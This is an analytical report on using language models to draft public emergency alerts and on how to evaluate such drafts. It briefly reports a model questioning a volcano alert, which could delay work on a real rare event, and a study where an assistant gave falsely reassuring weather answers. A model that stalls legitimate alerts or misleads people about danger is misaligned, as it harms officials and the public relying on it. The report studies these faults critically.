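American officials already have a free tool for drafting alerts. FEMA's *IPAWS Message Design Dashboard Now Available* describes a program that turns an official's entries into draft alerts of 90 and 360 characters for more than 50 hazards. Sutton, Olson and Cain (2024), in *The Message Design Dashboard*, describe it as template-based and built on the Lexicon. According to Nolan (2025), in *UAlbany Researchers Develop FEMA Dashboard to Support Emergency Alert Messaging*, the project took four years under a $2.8 million contract, and its staff trained more than 500 emergency managers. A company selling a language model for alerts should have to show that it does better than this dashboard, because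 it is easy to improve on writing alerts from scratch.

Templates don't cover every incident. The Lexicon's researchers expected new threats that were not on their list, and combinations such as a tornado and a flash flood at the same time. A model could draft a message from the approved statements for both hazards, but the official would have to resolve any conflict between them, since people shelter from a tornado on the lowest floor and escape a flood by going up.

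Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings* describes a test of freer writing by a publicly available model, to see whether it could act as an alert assistant for St. Mary's County, Maryland. The researchers prepared the model through prompting, which the article calls "training". They gave it guidance, sample alerts and FEMA's data on local hazards, then refined their instructions in response to the results. Guidehouse reports that the model produced complete messages within seconds and consistently kept to the character limits. When the researchers requested a volcano alert, the model's response cast doubt on whether Maryland had any volcanoes.

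These results are encouraging, but the article doesn't give the model's name, the number of messages or an error rate, so "consistently" could mean ten alerts or a thousand. Questioning an unlikely hazard, as in the volcano exchange, can catch a typing error, but it can also slow down an official when a rare event is really happening, and rare events are the ones that have no template.

Preppr's prompt is a middle option between letting a model write freely and limiting it to approved text. An official pastes it into a general-purpose model and answers questions about the facts one at a time. If the official describes the area by a radius, the model suggests streets or landmarks instead, because many people judge distance badly. Before drafting the alert, it shows a summary of the facts for the official to confirm. These features are sensible, and an agency could copy them even without using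 the product.

The prompt is about 31,000 tokens long, though the messages it produces are only a few dozen words. Roughly half its lines reproduce the Lexicon, so the model receives all the hazards each time, whereas a retrieval program would pass on just one. Some of its rules also conflict. One forbids the model to infer anything, but others require it to infer the location from the sender's name when it makes suggestions, and to infer the likely hazard from the wording of an existing alert. The prompt assigns the work to five "agents", including a writer and a compliance checker, but a single model plays all five roles, so a false assumption that causes an error in the draft may also cause the checker to miss it.

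Preppr sells an AI platform and Guidehouse sells consulting services, so both have a commercial interest in what they report, though Preppr has published its prompt under a licence that lets anyone inspect and change it. Their work helps show how to build a drafting tool, but it is much less useful for judging how often the drafts are right.

Training a model on example warnings may avoid the need for such long instructions. Olson found that only 8.5% of WEAs were complete, so a model trained on past warnings would learn to leave things out. Researchers have begun to write new training examples from expert guidelines instead.

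When no template fits a live alert, the model should write from approved text. It is best to let the model write freely only when drafting templates that staff have weeks to correct.

### What a confidence score means

Preppr's prompt has the model grade its own compliance and print a percentage beside each template, with 90% or more counted as high. Officials in a hurry will welcome this score, so it matters whether it reflects actual compliance.

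To calculate the score, the model adds 20% if a term appears in FEMA's examples, subtracts 15% if the term varies by region, and subtracts 25% if it has several valid interpretations. The rules don't specify a starting score, so the model could score the same message differently on two runs. They also favor familiar wording without checking whether the message is true, so "Leave now by Main Street" could score well even if Main Street is under water.

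The prompt requires at least 90% certainty for a life-threatening alert but only 70% under immediate time pressure. It doesn't specify which threshold applies when both conditions hold, as in an ammonia leak beside a housing estate. Using the lower one may be justified because delay can also kill people, but the least certain drafts would then go out in the emergencies where mistakes do the most harm.

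The model also calculates its overall confidence score too early. It displays the score after reviewing the collected facts but before writing the message, so the score the official sees before approving the draft can't reflect errors in the wording. One of the prompt's worked examples shows "98% (HIGH)", which gives the model a figure to copy. The prompt also instructs the model to hide the analysis behind the score.

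A score of 90% would be reliable if experts checked several hundred drafts with that score and found about 90% of them correct. The prompt's outline of its contents doesn't include such a test. Until someone runs one, the percentage is only text the model generated, and a high score is no reason to read a draft less carefully. A low score might still prompt an official to check the draft again.

For example, the prompt credits the Warning Lexicon to Sutton and three people who did not write it, and omits Sutton's two actual co-authors. It then tells the model to print that credit below templates based on the Lexicon. A model that followed every instruction would repeat the mistake and could reasonably score itself 100% for compliance.

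### Rewriting the ammonia alert

The simulated alert from Snair and colleagues is a good exercise because the county is imaginary, so nobody can look up a missing fact. The alert has several other faults besides the railway milepost and the unexplained "ERZ" and "SIP".

The worst term in the ammonia alert may be "LVL 3". Sutton (2025) explained in written testimony that some places use levels 1 to 3 for wildfires and floods, with level 3 meaning evacuate, but this alert orders people not to evacuate. It also opens with "HAZMAT INCIDENT" and names the chemical only in the next sentence. In *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message*, Sutton shows how such terms can leave readers guessing. When a wildfire alert mentioned "hazardous materials" near a marijuana farm, readers might have thought the marijuana was the danger.

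The alert doesn't explain how ammonia affects people or why they should stay where they are. Its first instruction begins at character 233, and there is no instruction to close windows. It refers people to "EAS", initials that few of them will recognize as the Emergency Alert System. At 372 characters, it is 12 over the limit for a phone alert.

Entering its contents in the form shows what a new draft can and can't include.

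| Field | What the alert and its caption supply | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Riverside County, Missouri; "RCEMA" | The agency's full name |
| Hazard | Confirmed release of anhydrous ammonia after a train derailment | How much has escaped |
| Impacts | Nothing | Effects specific to this leak |
| Where the hazard is | Milepost 28.3 on the BNSF railway | The nearest town or crossing |
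| Where people must act | "Generally" north of Highway 54 and west of I-49 | The northern and western limits |
| Protective action | Shelter in place; do not evacuate | Nothing essential |
| Time | Act immediately; alert stamped 08:15 | When the release began, and when the order will end |
| Updates | Local media | A web address or phone number |

Because the county has already decided that people should stay indoors, the right Lexicon entry is the one for a chemical release. Its sentence on exposure lists five effects and takes 135 characters, more than a third of the message. Cutting it to "difficulty breathing and possibly death" brings it down to 59. A chemical specialist might prefer to keep the burning eyes, which would help people recognise the gas. The longer draft reads:

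> Riverside County: AMMONIA RELEASE after train derailment. Exposure may cause difficulty breathing and possibly death. People north of Highway 54 and west of I-49: STAY indoors NOW. DO NOT evacuate. IF OUTSIDE OR DRIVING, go inside the nearest building. CLOSE doors and windows. TURN OFF all fans and heating and air conditioning. CHECK [web address]

The official would see it with this record of where each part came from:

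| Part of the draft | Characters | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, hazard and cause | 57 | Source and hazard fields |
| Effects of exposure | 59 | Lexicon, shortened |
| Who must stay indoors, and when | 62 | Location, action and time fields |
| Order not to evacuate | 16 | Protective action field |
| People outside or driving | 54 | Lexicon |
| Doors and windows | 24 | Lexicon |
| Fans, heating and air conditioning | 51 | Lexicon, shortened by one word |
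| Spaces between these statements | 6 | |
| **Total before the web address** | **329** | |

The word "CHECK" and the spaces around it bring the total to 336 characters, which leaves 24 for the web address. If the county has no page ready, it can leave out the "CHECK" instruction and send the other 329 characters.

The official should check the location most carefully. The draft drops the word "generally", which makes the boundary sound firmer than in the original. The boundary also has only two sides, so a family forty miles to the north-west fits the description as well as one beside the tracks. The county can limit which phones receive the alert, but people forward messages, so someone with the map should add the other two sides. The draft omits the train's location because the alert doesn't show that milepost 28.3 is inside the shelter area.

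Older phones need the short version:

> Riverside County: AMMONIA RELEASE. North of Highway 54 and west of I-49: STAY indoors NOW.

This message uses all 90 available characters. It leaves out the symptoms, the order not to evacuate and everything about windows and fans. "STAY indoors" also doesn't suit people who are outside when they read it, and an official might reasonably change it to "GO indoors", which is two characters shorter.

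A model that guessed at the blanks could make both messages look more finished. It might expand "RCEMA" to "Riverside County Emergency Management Agency", which is probably right, or say that the order ends at noon, although nobody has decided that. The web address would be the easiest blank to fill, and a mistake there would perhaps be the hardest to notice. The best-known Riverside County is in California, so a guessed address could send people in Missouri to a real emergency page that doesn't mention ammonia.

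## Measuring the quality of drafted warnings

The rewritten ammonia alert is clearer than the original, but one good draft is little evidence about the tool that helped write it. An agency needs to know how often the tool's drafts are complete, true and clear. It will probably have to find this out itself. Jensen and colleagues found that emergency managers have little time and little standardised information when they choose AI products. Six kinds of measure can help.

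| Measure | How an agency takes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Five contents | Check for source, hazard, location, protective action and time | Whether they are true or make sense |
| Factual match | Compare each statement with the incident record | Mistakes in the record, and misleading omissions |
| Readability | Apply a formula to word and sentence length | Meaning, jargon and tone |
| Expert correction | Count the edits an expert makes | How dangerous each error was |
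| Reader preference | Ask people which message is better | Whether they would act on it |
| Behaviour | Record what people do, and when | Which part of the message made the difference |

### Counting what a message contains

Checking whether a warning gives its source, hazard, location, time and protective action is quick, and it provides a record of human performance to compare models with. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, checked the 6,080 US phone alerts behind the 8.5% completeness figure. Officials left out the source and the time far more often than the hazard, location or protective action. *Ember Alerts*, a study of 1,284 wildfire alerts from 2020 to 2022, found a similar pattern and many acronyms.

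A company could unfairly compare its model's 360-character alerts with the 8.5% figure for the whole sample. About 69% of the alerts in the sample were 90-character messages, according to Olson's slides, and hardly any of those were complete. A model that writes 360-character alerts should be compared with the long human alerts, 21.1% of which contained everything. The sample also left out National Weather Service alerts, updates and cancellations, so it can't show how well officials write those.

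Even 21.1% is easy to exceed, because anyone can put a five-item checklist in a prompt. Guidehouse reported that every alert its model wrote contained all five items. But the jargon-filled ammonia alert from Snair and colleagues would also pass the checklist, since even the word "immediately" counts as a time, and so would an alert that sent people down the wrong highway.

Software can count how often warnings include particular kinds of content. In *Writing out the Storm*, Jit, Spinney and colleagues (2024) studied 9,181 weather alerts that Canada's environment department issued between June 2020 and December 2021. For each of the five most common alert types, they listed 105 to 150 words and phrases that signal a particular kind of content. "North" counted as a location, for example, but "northerly" did not, because it usually describes wind. They revised each list until it labelled at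 least 90% of a small sample correctly, then confirmed that accuracy on 50 more messages of each type.

Most of the alerts named the hazard and gave a time. Every heat warning recommended an action, but only 28% of special weather statements did, and only 15% of those statements mentioned who was most at risk. Only about half of the heat warnings gave a location in the body of the alert, which is the part Jit and colleagues analysed, but Canadian alerts list the affected places in a separate section above it.

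### Readability and what professionals made of it

Jit and colleagues also scored the alerts with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The five most common types averaged between 58 and 67. Public warnings should ideally score 80 to 100, about the level of a schoolbook for eleven-year-olds.

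The formula ignores meaning and works badly on very short texts. "Go to the dam now" scores 117, or "very easy", although it is dangerous advice when the dam is leaking. "Evacuate immediately" scores −176, far into the "very confusing" range, although most adults would understand it at once. An agency can use the score to find heavy paragraphs on a long advice page, but should not use it to choose between two phone alerts.

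Aiming for a reading level can also make a warning worse. Jit and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite alerts for fifth-grade readers while keeping the meaning, format and tone. In June and July 2023, they showed the results to ten emergency managers and risk communicators who had worked in Ontario. Most found the rewritten alerts too casual and feared that the public would take them less seriously. One compared them to something a friend might say. The rewritten alerts also still contained some of the jargon.

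The ten professionals were predicting how the public would react, and the researchers accept that a different prompt might have worked better. Current models are much better at following instructions about tone than ChatGPT was in 2023. But the conflict between simple words and an official tone doesn't depend on the model, and a readability score can't detect it.

In the same interviews, the researchers tested an idea for a text editor with a pop-up window that lists whatever the draft has left out. Most of the professionals liked it and wanted it to work like a spellchecker inside the programs they already used. They thought it would help fire and police chiefs who also have to write to the public. They were less impressed when the researchers filled the gaps with sentences from old alerts. One said the added text resembled a legal formality that told people to exercise caution without instructing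 them to do anything, even though the alert would have scored higher on a count of its contents.

The professionals saw only a picture of the tool, so the interviews are evidence that people want such a tool, but not that it produces better alerts. Jit and colleagues also warned that inexperienced writers, who need the most help, may be the most likely to accept a bad suggestion.

### Comparing a draft with the incident record

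To measure factual accuracy, a checker can split the draft into single statements and mark each as supported by the record, contradicted by it or absent from it. The checker then lists the essential facts in the record that the draft omits, because an ammonia alert could contain nothing false and still leave out the order not to evacuate.

The percentage of correct statements in a draft does not show how serious its errors are. A draft with nine correct statements out of ten scores 90%, even if the wrong one gives the evacuation route. An agency would do better to count how many drafts contain at least one wrong or unsupported instruction.

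A draft can also mislead without containing a false statement. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude with 117 cases based on real National Weather Service alerts. An alert was active in 69 cases, there was none in 32, and the other 16 were outside the United States. When the assistant could not see the alerts, some of its answers implied that conditions were calm. None of these answers denied that there was an alert, so a check for that false statement would have missed them all.

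Giving the assistant the real alerts removed the false reassurance, but an instruction about disclosure made no significant difference. With the alerts and a neutral prompt, however, the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases that had no alert, while with the prompt written for actual use it raised none. A test of emergencies alone would have missed this fault, so an agency's test should include cases with no emergency. Fadurudeen's exact rates are less certain than the pattern, because one person labelled all 342 answers to the alert cases, using categories written after a first look at them. The assistant also advised individuals rather than drafting alerts for officials.

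### Counting an expert's corrections

An agency can also give drafts to an expert and count the changes. The usual score is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, which researchers developed for machine translation:

HTER = (words inserted, deleted or replaced + phrases moved) ÷ words in the corrected text

Suppose a model writes, "The dam is failing. Leave now by Main Street and go to the high school." The official knows that Main Street will flood and changes "Main" to "Oak". That is one edit in a corrected text of 15 words, so HTER is 1/15, or about 0.07.

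Suppose another draft names the right street but begins, "The dam is currently in the process of failing." The official deletes five words to reach the same 15-word text, so HTER is 5/15, or 0.33. This harmless draft scores five times worse than the draft with the wrong street, which would have sent people into the water.

HTER therefore gives a rough estimate of how much editing a tool leaves for staff, but it is a poor measure of safety. The score also depends on the editor. If a draft names the wrong street and a tired expert misses the error and changes nothing, the draft scores zero, which is the best possible score.

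### How researchers built and checked CrisiText

Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *CrisiText*, used HTER and several other measures on a very large collection of practice warnings, which they built to train language models. (Gonella and colleagues had released a first version in 2025.)

The researchers began with descriptions of real emergencies, taking natural hazards from FEMA's archive of alerts from 2012 to 2024 and attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, which covers 1970 to 2020. Most of the archived earthquake alerts were tests, so the researchers instead used a model to generate descriptions of 100 fictional earthquakes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then turned each description into a list of up to 15 events in order.

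The same model wrote a warning of up to 300 characters for every event. Its prompt combined wording advice based on Sutton and Kuligowski's guidance with FEMA's safety instructions for that hazard. This produced 104,454 warnings for 17,771 scenarios of 13 types, ranging from 4,412 attacks to 70 volcanic eruptions.

For every good message, the model also wrote three deliberately bad ones. One was sensational but gave sound advice, another was calm but gave subtly wrong advice, and the third had both faults. One bad message about rain-soaked ground in western Washington said "Saturated Ground Chaos!" and suggested using towels to absorb the water around the home. These messages are useful for testing judges because researchers already know which of two messages a judge should reject.

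Two experts in crisis communication read 1,000 of the good messages, balanced across the types of emergency. They found wrong advice in five. Another 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". The average HTER was 0.11, or four to five edits in a message of about 40 words. Gonella and colleagues call this negligible, citing a study of machine translation.

Five wrong messages in 1,000 is a low rate, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At 0.5%, the whole collection would contain around 520 warnings with wrong advice, and a model trained on it would learn from all of them. The experts also flagged 19 hurricane and tornado messages in which GPT-4o-mini, without being asked, had added correct advice that was not in FEMA's instructions. An official who found such a sentence in a live alert would have to check it.

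### Human judges, model judges and kappa

Experts can't read every draft, so researchers often use a second language model to judge the drafts. Gonella and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B the events so far and two warnings, and asked it to pick the one with the better tone. In a separate run, they also gave it FEMA's instructions and asked it to pick the warning with the better advice.

To test this judge, they paid people online to compare 30 pairs of messages, with four people judging each pair. The model agreed with the human choices 83.33% of the time. That figure is partly luck, because two judges who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the share of agreement that chance would produce:

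kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. Gonella and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65, so the model judge's agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The observed agreement was 83.33%, which implies a chance agreement of about 52%, since (0.833 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) = 0.65.

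The pairs were easy to judge, however. One message in each was bad by design, and 24 of the 30 pairs concerned attacks or explosions. Even so, people with FEMA's instructions in front of them chose subtly wrong advice over good advice about 7% of the time. The model judge made the same mistake about 4% of the time.

Gonella and colleagues then used the same judge to rank four versions of their own model, whose drafts were much more alike. The top-ranked version for advice won 27.83% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The kappa from the easy pairs doesn't show that the judge can distinguish between such similar drafts. The judge also had to choose a winner every time, so it could not flag pairs in which both drafts were dangerous.

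### What training added

The model that Gonella and colleagues trained was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop and so could keep working when the internet fails. They compared two ways of training it. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the good message. Preference training, for which they used a method called ORPO, also shows it a bad message and penalises it for finding the bad one too likely compared with the good one:

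total penalty = supervised penalty + λ × preference penalty

The number λ sets how much the comparison counts. The scores measure how closely each draft matched the good message that GPT-4o-mini had written for the same event. One of them, ROUGE-1, measures the overlap in single words, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

| Version of the model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| No training, but guidelines and two examples in the prompt | 0.305 |
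| Preference training | 0.394 |
| Supervised training | 0.435 |
| Supervised, with FEMA's instructions | 0.431 |
| Supervised, with earlier messages about the same event | 0.451 |
| Supervised, with both | 0.453 |

Supervised training scored higher on overlap. The model judge chose the preference-trained version between 49% and 55% of the time, which is no clear difference. Because preference training also needs more computing power, the team continued without it.

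Earlier messages helped with familiar hazards, which fits the advice that an update should repeat the last message before changing it. Part of the gain may be artificial, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the messages for a scenario at once, so the earlier ones showed the style of the answer. Real updates, perhaps written by three officials on different shifts, would be less alike.

FEMA's instructions mattered more when the hazard was new to the model. The team trained the model on two of three hazards (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and tested it on the third. The instructions improved the advice in the messages but hardly changed the half that described the danger. The model judge chose the version with instructions in 74% of comparisons for attacks, 71% for winter weather and 63% for tornadoes. The gain was probably smallest for tornadoes because the original model had already learned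 that advice best, as FEMA's tornado text was more predictable to it than the other two. This is a reason for agencies to give the model the approved instructions every time, especially for rare events.

The team also trained a version to repair bad messages. Its repairs raised ROUGE-1 for messages with both faults from 0.266 to 0.380, while an untrained model barely improved them. The judge preferred the repaired messages 94% of the time for tone and 85% for advice. When it did not prefer the repaired advice, the original advice had usually been sound, so the repairs may sometimes have damaged it.

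This automatic editor received only the faulty message, without the list of events or FEMA's instructions. It could tone down a sensational alert, but nothing in its input showed that Main Street was under water. An agency that wants a tool to check officials' drafts would have to give it the incident record as well.

### What the CrisiText scores leave out

All the overlap scores use GPT-4o-mini's messages as the right answers, but those messages have faults. The prompt for the good messages called for a clear place and threat but not a source. None of the seven good messages printed in the paper names the sending agency, and three don't name a place either. One tells people in "surge-prone areas" to move to high ground, although the list of events names Melbourne, Palm Bay and Cocoa Beach. A draft that named those towns would have lost marks for differing from this message.

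The experts' low error count is compatible with this, because they were looking for problems in the messages, and a reviewer can approve every sentence of an alert without noticing that it doesn't name the sender. A tool needs to pass both checks, since counting contents and counting edits measure different things.

The prompt also instructed GPT-4o-mini to avoid words such as "dangerous" and "extreme", and not to mention the type of weapon, to avoid causing panic. Warning research gives little support for this concern, and the guidance behind the prompt recommends words that show how serious an event is. The effect is clear in a scenario about a bomb attack on a tax office in Aix-en-Provence, France. The untrained model wrote that there had been a bomb attack, but after training it called the attack "an incident". People nearby would have to find out elsewhere what had happened. The judge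 was unlikely to penalize this wording because it was instructed to reward calm language.

The collection can't test accuracy about real events, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes made up steps to fill out the list when a description of an attack was thin. Gonella and colleagues kept these steps, reasoning that the task did not require strictly factual reporting. They also say they did little analysis of factual accuracy and that their tools should assist experts, not replace them.

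The comparison with models that had no special training is also dated. When Llama-3.1-8B was given guidelines but no examples, its warnings averaged 391 characters, over the limit of 300. When given two examples, it often wrote about the wrong event in the list. The leading models of late 2026 would make far fewer such mistakes, so special training may now add less. Special training could still be worthwhile for a small model on a laptop, or for languages other than English, which a follow-up, *CrisiLangs* (2026), covers.

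### A fair test against officials

None of these studies gave a current model and a group of emergency managers the same facts and the same few minutes to write a warning. Guidehouse's perfect record and the 8.5% for real alerts therefore don't show that models write better warnings than officials. The officials were writing during real emergencies, many of them limited to 90 characters, while the model had test scenarios and a checklist.

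A fair test would start with records of past incidents, including some that needed no alert. For each incident, one official would write an alert alone, another would use FEMA's template-based dashboard, and a third would correct a model's draft, which is the arrangement agencies would use in practice. Reviewers would then judge the alerts without knowing who or what wrote them, and count dangerous errors separately from clumsy wording.

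Reviewers have to read many drafts to show that dangerous errors are rare. If they find none in *n* drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A county that reads 100 drafts without finding a dangerous error can rule out a rate above about 3%, but it would need 3,000 error-free drafts to rule out a rate above about 0.1%. No county office has time for that, but fifty offices could each read 60 drafts and pool the results if they all used the same model and the same instructions.

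### What readers prefer and what they do

Readers' opinions are easier to collect. *Comparing AI and human-generated health messages in an Arabic cultural context* asked people to rate human and AI road safety messages for the United Arab Emirates. They found the human messages slightly clearer but saw no significant difference in quality. These ratings don't show whether the messages made anyone drive more slowly.

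The University of Texas team behind Austin's chatbot ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook in February 2025. According to Texas Connect, the AI-written ones caused more concern, the human-written ones made people feel safer, and readers often found the AI-written ones more credible. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argued that concern may be more useful, because people who feel safe may not prepare. That is plausible, but the team tracked clicks, comments and likes, which don't measure whether people prepared. People also had days to think about these messages, which they would not have in a flash flood.

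Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, tried to measure whether people acted on warnings. The system, Climate RADAR, combines data on hazards and vulnerable residents and uses a language model to send each person tailored advice. The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and the average response time fell from 20.3 to 11.7 minutes.

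Lim's result doesn't show what better wording alone can do, because Lim tested the whole system, including its risk calculations and directions to shelters. If wording alone had that effect, it would matter more than any gain in drafting speed. In one simulation, the ordinary alert was only "Flood risk in your area", which almost any complete message should beat. The user study had 52 participants, and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them. Lim attributes the result to the study and a city pilot together, so it is hard to tell how many people acted, or in what setting. The time limit for acting is 20 minutes in one part of the paper and 15 in another.

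Agencies could get better evidence from the alerts they already send. The next day, they could briefly survey people about when they read the alert, what they did first and when they began to protect themselves. Memories are unreliable, and people who ignored the alert may not answer the survey either. Still, if officials kept each model's draft with the version they sent, a few years of answers would begin to show which wording shortened milling, the time people spend confirming a warning before they act on it.

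## Stating uncertainty without weakening the warning

An official often has to write a warning before anyone knows whether the danger is real. If a dam is leaking, engineers may need hours to find out whether it will hold, but the official can already be sure that people should leave. "The dam may fail, so leave now" states the uncertainty and still gives a clear instruction. The warning gets weaker if the instruction is hedged too, as in "residents may wish to consider leaving".

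### Four ways to state what is uncertain

| Method | In a warning about the dam | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A number | "There is about a 60% chance that the dam will fail tonight" | Engineers may have no sound basis for the figure |
| A range | "Water could arrive in 15 to 40 minutes" | People may plan around the later time |
| A phrase | "The dam is likely to fail" | Readers disagree about what "likely" means |
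| What is unknown, and when the next update comes | "Engineers do not yet know if the dam will hold. Next update by 6 pm" | People may wait for the update before leaving |

A numerical probability is more useful than a word like "likely" if engineers can defend the number, because a family with a newborn and a man with a fast car can each decide whether the risk is high enough for them to leave. If an engineer guessed 60% only because someone demanded a figure, "likely" is more honest. For arrival times, a short alert should give the early end of the range, since a household that plans for 40 minutes could drown if the water arrives in 20.

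CERC recommends admitting what is unknown, which suits the first half hour, when nobody has a figure yet. Doing so also commits the agency to a time for its next update. If an update promised for 6 pm arrives at 7:30, people are left wondering for 90 minutes what went wrong.

### What numbers and words do to trust

Officials sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. The best test of that fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people.

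In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK (1,484,000). One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group instead read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
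|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in both the number and its source, while the range made no significant difference to either. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 of a standard deviation compared with 0.55 for sentences, and hardly changed trust in the source. The pattern was the same for migration figures, whatever people already thought about migration.

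In a later test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%" did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

Two smaller findings also matter for warnings. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a figure as less certain, so people who read "estimated arrival 5 pm" probably won't realize that the water could come at 4:30. Doubling or halving the width of a range barely changed how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because few knew what a wide range for unemployment would be. A range of 15 to 40 minutes is easier to judge, since most people know roughly how long they need to load a car.

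These experiments concerned facts about the past and present, such as unemployment. A warning about the dam involves facts of that kind, such as how fast it is leaking now, but also a forecast of whether it will fail tonight. The participants reading about unemployment also didn't have to decide whether to leave home. The experiments are good evidence that giving an honest range does little harm to an agency's reputation, but they provide no evidence about whether people will evacuate.

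### When the odds justify acting

A simple rule shows how likely a hazard must be before acting is worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *p* the probability of the hazard. Someone who acts pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, an average loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

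Suppose leaving for the night costs a household $200 in motel bills and lost wages but could save the car and belongings it takes along, worth $10,000. Leaving is worth the money if the chance of losing them by staying is above 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%.

| Chance that the dam fails | Average loss from staying | Cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $200 | Stay |
| 2% | $200 | $200 | No difference |
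| 10% | $1,000 | $200 | Leave |
| 60% | $6,000 | $200 | Leave |

*L* includes only the losses that leaving would prevent. The house will flood whether or not anyone is in it, so its value is not included.

Under this rule, the household is right to leave at a 10% chance of failure, even though its street will stay dry nine times out of ten. When the possible loss is large and the burden of acting is small, most warnings worth acting on will be false alarms. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that officials are warning too often.

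This rule isn't enough for a public warning. The household's calculation left out the lives of the people in it, and including them at any reasonable value pushes the threshold far below 2%. The same message also goes to thousands of households with different thresholds. Leaving is harder for a worker who will lose a shift, or for a care home whose frailest residents might not survive the bus journey. The official who sends the alert doesn't bear those burdens, but may face political consequences if the dam holds. FEMA originally set a minimum likelihood of 50% for phone alerts, which makes sense as a limit on how often to interrupt everyone but is 25 times this household's threshold.

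Waiting an hour may bring a better forecast, but it may also use up the time people needed to leave. The rule also ignores how one decision affects later ones. If a false alarm tonight makes people ignore next year's warning, tonight's alert does more harm than the calculation includes.

### Odds and advice in an experiment on icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, put people in this position, with ice instead of a flood. Players managed a town's winter roads. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, then chose whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and an unsalted road that froze cost $5,000, so under the rule, players should salt when the chance of freezing is 20% or more.

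The computer used a different threshold for each group. The most cautious threshold recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and 68% of those recommendations were false alarms, compared with 53% at the least cautious threshold of 40%. Both extremes led to worse decisions. Raising the threshold from the correct 20% to 30% reduced false alarms slightly but made no significant difference to how well people decided or how often they followed the advice.

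Showing the chance of freezing beside the advice helped with both. With the threshold at 20%, players who saw only the advice made choices that would cost an average of $1,050 a night in the long run, compared with $920 for perfect play. Players who also saw the chance of freezing averaged $991, so showing it removed almost half of the avoidable cost.

Odds without advice were less reliable. In an earlier version of the game, where salting was justified once the chance of freezing reached 17%, players who saw the odds made better decisions overall than players who saw only a temperature. But they salted less often when the chance was between 17% and 23%, perhaps because 20% sounds small. Of the 155 players who saw odds, only two described anything like the cost-loss rule when asked about their strategy. The public won't do this arithmetic during a flood, so an alert that gives a probability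 should always include the instruction.

The players were students with a few dollars at stake, and they made the same choice dozens of times and saw the result each time, while someone living below a dam has to decide once whether to leave. The game shows that ordinary people can use a probability to make a decision, which officials often doubt, but it doesn't show how many people would leave home because of one.

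### The dispute over false alarms

Most researchers long accepted Mileti and Sorensen's finding that people tolerated hurricane warnings despite frequent false alarms, but evidence from tornadoes has since cast doubt on it. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) describes an analysis by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), even after allowing for each tornado's strength and the length of the warning. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

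Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of severe weather to find out what they had done, which casualty figures don't show. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over three years. For every ten percentage points higher the ratio was, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower.

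The same survey makes that result hard to explain. Most areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the actual ratio did not predict their estimates. If people hardly notice false alarms, it is hard to see how false alarms could change their behaviour. Something else about those counties may be responsible, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

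By contrast, Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no sign that a county's false-alarm ratio or number of warnings affected whether people said they had acted. Respondents estimated the ratio at about 39%, but it averaged about 87% in their counties. They mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning, 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

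The southeastern surveys disagree with Trainor's estimate even after allowing for their margins of error, which leave room for a drop of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for every ten points, a third of that estimate. An effect of about that size would just about fit both sets of results. Neither set is decisive, since both rely on what people remember or choose to report. Also, 30% of the southeastern respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm, which left less variation to study.

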